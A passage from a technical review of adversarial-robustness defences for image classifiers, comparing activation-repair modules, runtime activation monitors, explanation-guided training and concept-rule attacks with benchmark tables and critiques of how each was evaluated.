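$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\log p_y(f^+) - \log p_{y'}(f^-).$$

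The suspicious part therefore collects the evidence for the rival, which is what a new-activation attack adds. A second small network $R$ then computes a correction,

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\,R(f^-),$$

and a further loss, $-\log p_y(\tilde f^-)$, trains it to make the suspicious part point to the right class. The rest of the classifier receives $f^+ + \tilde f^-$. Unlike CAS, FSR needs no provisional label at test time.

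Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 44.11% |
| Separates, then removes the suspicious part | 44.96% |
| Repairs everything without separating | 45.47% |
| Separates and repairs | 46.41% |
| Separates with a hard on-or-off mask, and repairs | 44.26% |

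Removal alone improved accuracy by less than a point, so most of the gain came from repair. In the full network, classifying from the suspicious part alone gave 28.39% accuracy, and classifying from the repaired part alone gave 44.52%. The repair network evidently recovers some information about the right class from activations that CAS would have suppressed.

The separation may matter less than the method's name implies. Repairing everything gave 1.4 of the 2.3 points. The module also adds 1.26 million parameters to a network of 11.17 million, so some of the benefit may come from the extra layers near the output. Comparing FSR with a plain network of the same size would help settle this.

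The hard mask is the version closest to a set of predicates, and it gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the soft mask learns better and avoids gradient masking. FSR also lowered clean accuracy from 85.02% to 81.46%, and they accept that a module that detects harmful activations will sometimes "repair" an image that nobody attacked. The idea has still spread to classifiers that combine several views of the same object, where *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar repair layer.

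### What happened when other groups ran the tests

Four papers have measured these methods on the same kind of network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The most recent is *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026). All the figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, though Yan and colleagues used only two of its attacks and 2,000 images.

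| Tested by | No module | CAS | CIFS | FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 41.90% | 44.74% | | |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% | |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | 46.41% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% | 45.92% |

Each method does best in the paper that introduced it. CAS gained 2.8 points over the plain network in its own paper, but later results range from 1.3 points below the plain network to 0.1 above. CIFS gained 2.2 points in its own paper and lost slightly in later tests. FSR gained 2.3 points in its own paper and 1.6 in another group's test, the only outside test of it included here.

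Gonçalves and colleagues also covered all 18 combinations of two network sizes, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. CAS and CIFS lowered AutoAttack accuracy in all 18, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. FSR raised it in 14, by at most 1.6 points, and lowered it in four, by up to 1.8.

The paper's own module, A3, divides the channels into two groups with a learned mask and scales each group down according to its share of the total activation. During training only, the module also produces a copy in which it scales the same channels up. The training loss penalises the network whenever the scaled-up copy gives a better answer than the scaled-down one.

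A3 improved on plain adversarial training in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points under AutoAttack. Given what happened to CAS and CIFS, it would be sensible to wait for an independent test of these gains.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off at test time | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

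The active module seems to add seven points under PGD but adds only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent protection probably came from hindering PGD rather than from real robustness. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found that longer and larger attacks did more damage, as they should, but Popovic and colleagues' warning about such checks applies here too.

The other 2.4 points remain with the module off, so they come from the network's ordinary weights. This is encouraging for the hinge penalty on inactive features, which would also act only during training. But it isn't direct evidence, because A3's losses concern the labels and scores of the two copies and don't limit any feature.

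### Limiting activations without knowing the class

Some earlier defences cut down activations without asking which class they supported. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, dropped activations at random, mostly small ones, from networks that had already finished training. In each layer the method draws $r$ times from the units, with unit $j$ coming up with probability

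$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

where $h_j$ is its activation. Units that never come up are set to zero. According to the formula in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, the method divides each surviving activation by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, the chance that it survives. On average, then, every activation keeps its value. The rule favours whatever is strong, so a rival's feature is safe from pruning once an attacker has made it strong enough.

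In tests by Athalye and colleagues, this defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) later found, in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, that the team's copy of the defence contained a mistake that weakened it. The original attack didn't work on the correct version, but a new one reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The conclusion held, but it had rested on a faulty experiment for two years, which suggests that evaluations need checking as much as defences do.

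The defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This limits how many neurons can be active, but an attacker can stay within the limit by swapping one active neuron for another. Suppose the fox network keeps its two largest features, which are features 1 and 2 on the clean photograph. An attacker who lowers feature 2 from 3 to 1.9 and raises feature 3 from 1 to 2 makes the network keep features 1 and 3 instead. Wolf then wins by 2.6, compared with about 1.1 under the same attack without the rule.

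The method's jumps, which occur because a tiny change in the picture can change which neurons win, are meant to spoil the attacker's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues chose to re-evaluate the method partly because earlier work had called this kind of gradient masking a fundamental flaw. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that they overcame the masking with 400 steps of PGD and a better gradient estimate, obtained by averaging.

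Bai and colleagues tested both defences on a ResNet-18. The stronger attack averaged over the random pruning in one defence and used averaged gradients against the other.

| Defence | Clean pictures | PGD, 20 steps | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | 79.13% | 46.35% | 19.98% |
| k-winners-take-all | 76.48% | 50.72% | 16.72% |

Both networks appear to have been trained on attacked images, which would explain why their accuracy didn't fall to zero. But they were still far less robust than a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. A plausible explanation is that the defences also disrupted the gradients used by the training attack, so the networks were trained on weak examples.

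CAS kept 53.20% and 56.47% accuracy under the same two stronger attacks, which Bai and colleagues took as evidence that its robustness was real. But it kept only 48.88% under ordinary PGD. The two attacks did less damage than this simpler one, so the results are weak evidence of robustness. Neither attack targeted the CAS module alone.

### Why training on attacked pictures wasn't enough

Every method here that kept a gain was trained on attacked pictures. CAS and CIFS, which lost their gains, were also trained this way, and the two networks in the last table probably were too. Adversarial training looks necessary for these methods but not sufficient. A badly designed module can even remove some of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

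The methods differ in how much the attacked network depends on a single hard choice. CAS picks one class, k-winners-take-all picks the winning neurons, and the unsuccessful version of FSR picks which values to treat as reliable. A small change in the picture can flip any of these choices, and the gradient doesn't reflect this. FSR with a soft mask avoids the problem, and it kept part of its gain. A3 also did slightly better with a soft mask (47.28%) than with a hard one (46.83%). But its hard version still beat the plain network, so a hard choice doesn't always ruin a defence that gets most of its benefit from training.

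These comparisons come from a few modules that differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train two networks on the same attacks, one with a penalty on new activations and the other with a module that suppresses them, and then attack both as strongly as possible.

### Raising an alarm instead

A detector only has to flag an abnormal pattern of activations, not classify the attacked picture correctly. Lu and colleagues built *SafetyNet* (2017) on the idea that attacked pictures produce different combinations of active neurons in a network's late layers than clean ones do. Their detector turns each late ReLU output into one of a few discrete levels, which gives every picture a code. With two levels, the code is a list of predicates.

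A support vector machine, a standard classifier that compares new cases with stored ones, then decides whether the code looks attacked. In its usual form the score is

$$s(u) = b + \sum_i w_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert u - u_i \rVert^2},$$

where $u$ is the new code, the $u_i$ are codes from training, and the weights $w_i$ are positive for attacked examples and negative for clean ones. For on-or-off codes, the squared distance is the number of predicates that differ. Only stored codes that differ in few places have much influence.

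Lu and colleagues report that SafetyNet reliably detected kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, and that it was very hard to fool the classifier and the detector together. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists three standard attacks that SafetyNet caught. The difficulty of fooling both is weaker evidence than it seems, because discrete codes mask the gradient. An attacker today would replace the discrete levels with a smooth substitute, or use a feature adversary, which would give the detector a normal code.

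Runtime monitors don't need attacked examples. The one in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records, for each class, every on-or-off pattern that the training pictures produce in a chosen layer. It raises an alarm when a new picture's pattern isn't among those recorded for the predicted class. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a variant that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values in training and counts anything outside that range as new.

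Both kinds of monitor treat activations never seen in training as suspicious, but unaltered pictures often produce new activations too. Suppose a monitor stores the highest value of each of 512 features over 1,000 training pictures of foxes. A new, unaltered fox photograph has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the stored value for any given feature. If the features were independent, about 40% of such photographs would exceed at least one stored value and trigger an alarm.

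*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, describes a more tolerant rule that raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons are out of bounds. In the fox example, requiring three records would reduce the false alarms to about 1.5%, but that figure assumes the features are independent, and real features aren't. A fox in deep snow, or one photographed from behind, may push dozens of them out of range together, which would trigger the alarm more readily than a careful attack that moves each feature only slightly. The alarm means that the network was trained on few such pictures, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of an attacker.

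Monitors that store patterns can also be more tolerant if they accept any pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most a few neurons. With 200 neurons, each recorded pattern covers 201 patterns if one difference is allowed, and 20,101 if two are. There are $2^{200}$ possible patterns, so the monitor still rejects most of them, but it may accept the ones an attacker needs. In VisionLogic's example of the jay, PGD switched off one predicate and switched on two, and the network answered "tray". A monitor that compared patterns only with the clean jay's would miss this attack if it allowed three differences. If the monitor had also recorded the clean patterns for "tray" pictures, the attacker would still need to match one of those.

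The data structure that stores the 2018 monitor's patterns also limits it to around 200 neurons in practice. For larger layers, its inventors suggest watching only the neurons that matter most to the class, which in the last layer are those with the largest weights. In ResNet-50, this would leave more than 1,800 features unchecked, and an attacker could spread the attack across them.

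## Does training a model on its explanations make it harder to attack?

Explanation-guided training can make a network harder to attack, mostly by making it less sensitive to small changes in the picture. It adds a term to the training loss that depends on how the network reaches its answer, whereas masks, modules and monitors act on the network's activations once an attacked picture has arrived. Training the network to rely on particular parts of the picture has added little robustness beyond what adversarial training provides, and no version of explanation-guided training has clearly beaten adversarial training in a strong test.

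### Penalising the wrong reasons

A model trained on hospital records once learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than other patients. The records did show this pattern, but only because hospitals had given the patients with asthma better care. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wanted to stop models from relying on misleading cues like this.

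Their explanation of a prediction is the input gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to each input. A person marks the inputs that shouldn't matter, so that $A_{nd} = 1$ if input $d$ is irrelevant for training example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$-\sum_n \log q_{y_n}(x_n) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log q_k(x_n) \Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 ,$$

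where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The first sum rewards right answers, the middle one penalises sensitivity to the marked inputs, and the last is a common penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues penalise wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones because a network that is far from changing its mind should have small gradients even on relevant inputs. Nobody knows in advance how large a good gradient should be.

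In one test, each picture of a handwritten digit had a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Marking the squares as irrelevant during training restored the network's test accuracy to about 96%, its level on normal digits.

Ross and colleagues mention adversarial examples only as a possible future use, and their method has an obvious gap as a defence. A person can find and mark a misleading cue because it is already in the training data, but an attacker chooses the change after training and can put it on the digit itself, where $A$ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

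Marking every pixel closes that gap because the penalty then covers the whole input gradient. Drucker and Le Cun proposed such a penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise.

### Why small gradients limit small changes

For a small change $\delta$ to a picture, the loss is roughly its old value plus each pixel's change times that pixel's gradient:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

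An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ does the most harm by moving every pixel the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss. To this approximation, the loss rises by

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \;=\; \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right| .$$

Tiny gradients can add up to a large change in the loss. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each has a gradient of only 0.001, changing each number by 4/255 can raise the loss by about 2.4, which cuts the probability of the correct class to less than a tenth of what it was.

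The approximation leaves out curvature. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the true rise can exceed the estimate by up to $\tfrac{K}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$. A penalty on the gradient at the clean picture doesn't control $K$ directly, so a network could learn a loss that is flat at the picture and steep just beyond it, which would be gradient masking.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) was the first close study of the penalty as a defence. It used small networks and images of digits and letters. Networks trained with the penalty resisted attacks made for other networks well, often better than adversarially trained networks when the changes to the images were large, but they were still vulnerable to attacks made for them. Many of the attacks took only one step, as did the attack used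 for adversarial training, so the comparison gives little evidence about robustness against PGD.

They also argued that the penalised networks made more understandable mistakes. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an attacker had altered until a network misread them. People agreed with the penalised network's wrong answer on 16.4% of its MNIST digits, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. The study left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show that the penalty has an advantage over adversarial training.

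Later tests were more demanding. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, found that adversarial training was about 5 points more robust than their best penalised networks but took more than twice as long. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the sum of gradient sizes, the quantity in the formula above. Their results below are for changes of up to 4/255.

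| Training | Clean pictures | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Small gradients | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Gradients that follow edges | 76.80% | 35.02% |
| Adversarial, with a three-step attack | 77.20% | 56.12% |

The penalty on gradient size came within five points of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. Logit squeezing, another penalty that needs only clean pictures, had collapsed under stronger attacks. The gradient penalty withstood AutoAttack, including its query-only attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its robustness.

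The result depends heavily on the activation function. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the same penalty gave 6.82% robust accuracy and ruined clean accuracy. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smoother GELU, the penalty gave 30.00% robust accuracy, compared with 32.64% for adversarial training. The penalty is hard to minimise in a ReLU network because the gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. VisionLogic's ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so a defender would probably have to change the activation function before adding a gradient penalty. The fall and rise penalties don't have this problem, because they depend on feature values rather than gradients.

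The edge row in the table comes from a test of whether the form of an explanation matters as well as its size. In robust networks the gradient tends to follow the outlines in a picture, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that its gradients pointed in the same direction as an edge map, regardless of their size. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35%. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* by training gradients to be small and to match an interpretable map.

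This is the best evidence that the explanation itself can help, though following edges may shrink the gradients as a side effect. The edge map covers the background as well as the object, so the network didn't become robust by learning to rely on the object.

### Keeping the explanation stable

Since attackers can change an explanation without changing the label, some researchers train networks to keep their explanations steady. The method in Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Robust Attribution Regularization*, uses integrated gradients, which divide a change in the loss among the pixels. Moving in a straight line from a clean picture $x$ to an altered one $x'$, pixel $i$ contributes

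$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt ,$$

and the contributions add up exactly to $L(x') - L(x)$. Training minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\big| .$$

Removing the absolute values and setting $\lambda$ to 1 turns the second term into the largest possible rise in the loss. The whole expression is then the largest loss the attacker can cause, which adversarial training minimises. Replacing the integral with a one-step estimate gives an input-gradient penalty. Chen and colleagues therefore see both defences as weaker forms of attribution stability, because adversarial training allows large contributions to cancel out and the input-gradient penalty estimates them crudely.

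Their theory also covers neurons inside the network, which brings it close to predicates. For the margin at the final layer, the contribution of feature $j$ is $d_j\,(z_j(x') - z_j(x))$. In the earlier example, where the weight differences $d_j$ are 2, 1 and −3, suppose an attack raises feature 1 from 2 to 3 and feature 3 from 0 to 2/3. The contributions are +2 and −2, so the margin stays at 4.5, but their absolute values add up to 4. Attribution stability would penalise the helpful rise in feature 1 as heavily as the harmful rise in feature 3, whereas the hinge penalties ignore the rise in feature 1.

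The experiments applied the penalty to pixels, not to features. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| | Adversarial training | Stable attributions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.47% | 81.43% | 88.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.01% | 65.95% | 70.26% |
| Traffic signs | 83.24% | 75.24% | 77.12% |
| Flowers | 41.91% | 24.26% | 47.06% |

Training for attribution stability alone protected models less well than adversarial training on all four datasets, and combining the two did best only on flowers. The flower percentages all fit a test set of 136 pictures, which would mean the combination led by seven pictures. The explanations did become more stable. On Fashion-MNIST, the overlap between the 100 most important pixels before and after an attack on the explanation was 46% with adversarial training and 72% with the combination. Chen and colleagues say that training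 never reduced the penalty very far, so better optimisation might improve the results.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make its explanations more stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that adversarial training is particularly effective at stabilising attributions on CIFAR-10.

### Why one heatmap isn't enough

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved a direct link between explanations and margins. They used class activation maps. Let $I_k(x)$ be the map for class $k$, scaled so that its values add up to the score $F_k(x)$. If an attack changes the answer from $c$ to $k$, then

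$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert I_c(x) - I_c(x')\rVert_1 + \lVert I_k(x) - I_k(x')\rVert_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(F_c(x) - F_k(x)\big).$$

A map must change by at least as much as its total does. A successful attack has to close the gap between the two scores, so the combined change in the two maps must be at least the original margin. The fox photograph has a margin of 0.8 over wolf, so any successful attack towards wolf changes the fox and wolf maps by at least 0.8 in total. If training could guarantee that every allowed change to the photograph alters the maps by less than that, none could switch the label to wolf.

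The inequality needs both maps because an attacker can leave the fox map alone and change only the wolf map, as in a pure new activation. Boopathy and colleagues tested this by training one network to keep only the correct class's map stable and another to keep the rival classes' maps stable as well. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the first network kept 12.5% accuracy under PGD and the second kept 79.0%. This is some of the clearest experimental evidence that a defence has to cover both causes, deactivation and new activation.

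Their comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training and TRADES both kept 17.0% accuracy under a 200-step attack. Two versions of map stability kept 27.0% and 29.0%, and combining the better one with adversarial training gave 33.5%. But 17% is far below the 47% that adversarial training reached in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. The ordinary network in this comparison classified only 76.5% of clean pictures correctly, so none of the networks seems to have trained well.

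The attack also looks faulty, because it left the ordinary network at 6% accuracy at every limit from 6/255 to 10/255, when PGD should have brought it to zero. With only 200 test pictures, the figures are uncertain by several points.

On MNIST, where the baseline was sound, adversarial training kept 89.0% accuracy at the limit used in training, and the better version of map stability kept 84.5%. Map stability did better when the attacker exceeded that limit, which might matter to a defender who can't be sure what the attacker's limit is. At 0.4, adversarial training fell to 0%, map stability kept 38.5%, and the two together kept 62.0%.

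Boopathy and colleagues also tried the 2019 attribution method on their own small MNIST network. The network kept only 0.5% accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 0.3, while the 2019 paper had reported 81.43% for a different network.

### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

The most ambitious claim comes from another group. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with several terms that act on heatmaps. Their method, EGAT, minimises

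$$L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{egl}} + L_{\text{reg}} .$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on clean pictures. The other three losses use a heatmap $\Phi(x)$ from Grad-CAM, a method closely related to class activation maps.

The adversarial loss compares a clean picture $x$ with its PGD-attacked version $x'$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big) + 0.2\,\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\rVert_2 .$$

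It asks for stable probabilities and a stable heatmap. The explanation-guided loss $L_{\text{egl}}$ is a cross-entropy between the heatmap and a target map $M(x)$ of the places that should matter. The regulariser works on a blend $\tilde x$ of two pictures from the same class:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = L(\theta, \tilde x, y) + \lVert \tilde\Phi - \Phi(\tilde x)\rVert_1 + \lVert \Phi(x)\rVert_1 .$$

It trains the network to classify the blend correctly, to give it a heatmap that matches $\tilde\Phi$, the blend of the two original heatmaps, and to keep heatmaps small.

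Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two image collections. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four sources, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal from cameras at four locations. They attacked with PGD, using 10 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.02. The table compares EGAT's accuracy under attack with that of six earlier methods. The fourth column shows EGAT without $L_{\text{egl}}$.

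| | Ordinary training | Best rival | EGAT without $L_{\text{egl}}$ | EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 77.43% | 97.34% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 7.31% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 12.38% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 15.55% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 41.93% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.42% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 3.83% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
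| Location 100 | 12.13% | 24.01% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

EGAT outperformed the other methods by a very large margin, and its clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. But the other methods didn't include a network with plain PGD training, so the margin may only show that adversarial training works. The obvious missing comparison is with a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES on the same images, because the KL term in $L_{\text{adv}}$ is almost the same as the one in TRADES.

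The ablation supports this suspicion. Removing $L_{\text{egl}}$ raised average robust accuracy from 56.5% to 58.1%. Accuracy rose on five of the eight datasets, didn't change on LabelMe, and fell by less than a point on the other two. Removing $L_{\text{adv}}$ instead cut robust accuracy to 11.32% on LabelMe and 4.35% at Location 46. The network in the fourth column still had the terms that keep heatmaps stable, so the ablation can't show whether those terms help.

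Chen and colleagues accept that $L_{\text{egl}}$ can reduce robustness somewhat, but defend it because it improves the explanations. Their measurements only partly support this defense. When they removed the highlighted region, where a larger fall in the predicted probability is better, the full method did better than the version without $L_{\text{egl}}$ on four of the eight datasets. When they kept only the highlighted region, where a smaller fall is better, the full method did better on only two.

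The choice of target may be the cause. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the picture as $M(x)$ to avoid paying people to mark the important regions. Chen and colleagues argue that the copy captures contrast and outlines, but its values only measure brightness. In a picture of a black dog in snow, the snow is brighter, so this target would train the network to focus on the snow instead of the dog.

Better maps did help in another test, where the network classified clean pictures from sources it hadn't trained on. With maps marked by people, accuracy on VOC2007 rose from 46.59% to 56.80%. The paper doesn't report whether such maps also improve robust accuracy, which would be a fairer test of the idea.

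The attack may also have been too weak, because an ordinary network shouldn't keep 38.51% accuracy under PGD at this limit. In tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 0.25% on ImageNet under a 10-step attack with a slightly smaller limit, though a classifier with 1,000 classes has far more possible wrong answers than one with five. EGAT also beat its rivals under three other attacks, and its accuracy fell steeply as the changes grew, which is a good sign, but the tests did not include AutoAttack.

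Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that EGAT is more stable than standard adversarial training. They bound the change in the output by the gradient on the background plus a curvature term, much like the expansion above. The bound is reasonable, but they don't prove that EGAT makes either term smaller. They infer this from what the losses are meant to do. The proof also uses the network's gradient as the explanation, while the experiments use Grad-CAM.

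### Penalising a concept inside the network

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) penalise a network's use of a concept, which is much closer to acting on a predicate than the earlier methods, which act on pixels or heatmaps. They look for a direction $h$ in the activations $a(x)$ of a late layer that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Their preferred $h$ points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. In controlled tests on VGG-16, its average alignment with the true direction was above 90%, compared with less than 60% for directions from standard classifiers.

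They then fine-tune the network with the extra loss

$$\big(\nabla_a F_k(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2 ,$$

which is zero when a small step along $h$ leaves the score of class $k$ unchanged. They can apply it to a single class. When a network had learned to recognise a fish, the tench, by a timestamp in the corner of the photograph, they taught it to ignore timestamps for that class alone, so "digital clock" could still use them.

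One of their tests is called an "LSB attack", but it doesn't involve adversarial examples. They hid a message in the least significant bits of some skin photographs, so that a nearly invisible watermark was associated with one diagnosis. The penalty raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 from 34.9% to 57.0% when every test picture carried the watermark, and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 76.2% to 74.3%. The watermark was the same kind of cue in training and in testing. They didn't search for changes that would fool the trained network, either in this test or in their main experiments, so whether the penalty stops attacks remains open.

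There are good reasons to doubt that training a model on its explanations makes it harder to attack. If $h$ stands for a single feature $j$ in the final layer, the gradient of $F_k$ along it is the weight $W_{kj}$, so the penalty is $W_{kj}^2$. Minimising this penalty removes the feature from the decision without making the feature any more stable. In the invented fox and wolf network, removing wolf's weight on feature 3 would stop the attack that raises this feature from 1 to 2, and fox would win by 8 to 5.2, but the network would also lose its best evidence for real wolves.

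Dreyer and colleagues also freeze every layer up to the one that contains $h$, because the direction would otherwise change during training. An attacker can therefore move the activations as easily as before and choose another direction that still affects the score. The penalty suits features that a class should never have used, such as timestamps. To keep a useful predicate stable, a defender would have to train the encoder too.

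### Deciding from a written explanation

A heatmap describes a decision but isn't used to make it. Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, tested models that base the decision on a written explanation. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the task is to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For the premise "A Land Rover is being driven across a river" and the hypothesis "A vehicle is crossing a river", one model writes an explanation such as "Land Rover is a vehicle", and a second model chooses the label from that explanation alone.

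An ordinary classifier that reads the two sentences directly was right 90.13% of the time, compared with 87.97% for the best explaining system. The second model scored 97.47% when it received explanations written by people, so most of the errors come from the generated explanations. An explanation can also omit information needed to choose the label. For example, "A woman is a person" can accompany "implies" or "contradicts", depending on the hypothesis.

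The attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace words with others of similar meaning until the label changes. The table compares the accuracy of the ordinary classifier and the best explaining system after each attack.

| Attack | Sentence attacked | Direct | Through an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Premise | 24.93% | 28.74% |
| TextFooler | Hypothesis | 10.33% | 16.31% |
| BERT-Attack | Premise | 19.26% | 25.40% |
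| BERT-Attack | Hypothesis | 9.16% | 16.11% |

Explanations added between 4 and 7 points, but most attacks still succeeded. The quality of the explanations mattered, since two systems with weaker explanation writers did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier when TextFooler attacked the premise.

Model size could account for some of the gain. The best explaining system combines three language models with about 360 million parameters in total, while the ordinary classifier has 110 million. Koulakos and colleagues didn't compare the system with an ordinary classifier of the same size.

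In this design an attacker can't change the label without changing the explanation, so a defence that kept the explanation fixed would also keep the label fixed. This isn't true of networks explained by VisionLogic's predicates or by heatmaps. But the model that writes the explanation still reads the attacked sentence, and the results suggest that changing a few words is usually enough to change the explanation.

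## Do rules over named concepts make a classifier harder to attack?

Rules such as "a red octagon is a stop sign" have made classifiers harder to attack mainly when the attacker ignored the rules. An attacker who accounts for them can often satisfy them and still make the classifier choose the wrong label. The largest gains come from systems that recognise the concepts with separate detectors, but the main tests of that design attacked only one part of the system.

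The predicates in this section are statements that a person can check, such as "this sign is red", whereas VisionLogic's are thresholds on unnamed features. People can therefore write rules in advance for how the predicates should relate to each other, and a defence can look for pictures that break those rules.

### Turning a rule into a target

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed Concept-based Property Attacks, which search for a small change that makes a network break such a rule. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a longer paper with the same title.

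A traffic-sign network outputs "stop sign" but not "red" or "octagonal", so Dankworth and colleagues attach a small linear classifier for each concept to one of the network's hidden layers. They train these classifiers on labelled pictures without changing the network's own weights. For traffic signs, they generated 7,227 pictures that mix shapes, colours and symbols, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. On real roads almost every octagonal sign also says "STOP", so a classifier trained on real photographs could not learn to tell the two concepts apart.

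The classifiers give each concept a value between 0 and 1. PGD needs the truth of the whole rule as a number too, and fuzzy logic supplies one. In the Gödel version, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. The rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" is the same as "not both red and octagonal, or a stop sign". With the values $r$, $o$ and $s$, its truth is

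$$\max\big(1-\min(r,o),\; s\big).$$

The product version multiplies instead, which gives $1 - r\,o\,(1-s)$. These invented values show how the two versions behave.

| | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth (Gödel) | Truth (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Label attacked | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Label and "red" attacked | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

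In the last row, the network misses the stop sign but the rule still holds, because the network no longer detects red. Dankworth and Schwalbe suspected that ordinary attacks often work this way, by suppressing a concept, which also makes the network miss the label. To break the rule, an attack must make the network miss the stop sign while still detecting "red" and "octagonal", so suppressing either concept does not work. The researchers expected such images to be especially useful for retraining.

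A rule can also go from the label to a concept. "A stop sign must be octagonal" has the truth value $\max(1-s,\,o)$, which is 0.8 on the clean picture. Lowering the "octagonal" score to 0.1 breaks the rule without changing the label, so the picture would count as a failure for an ordinary attack.

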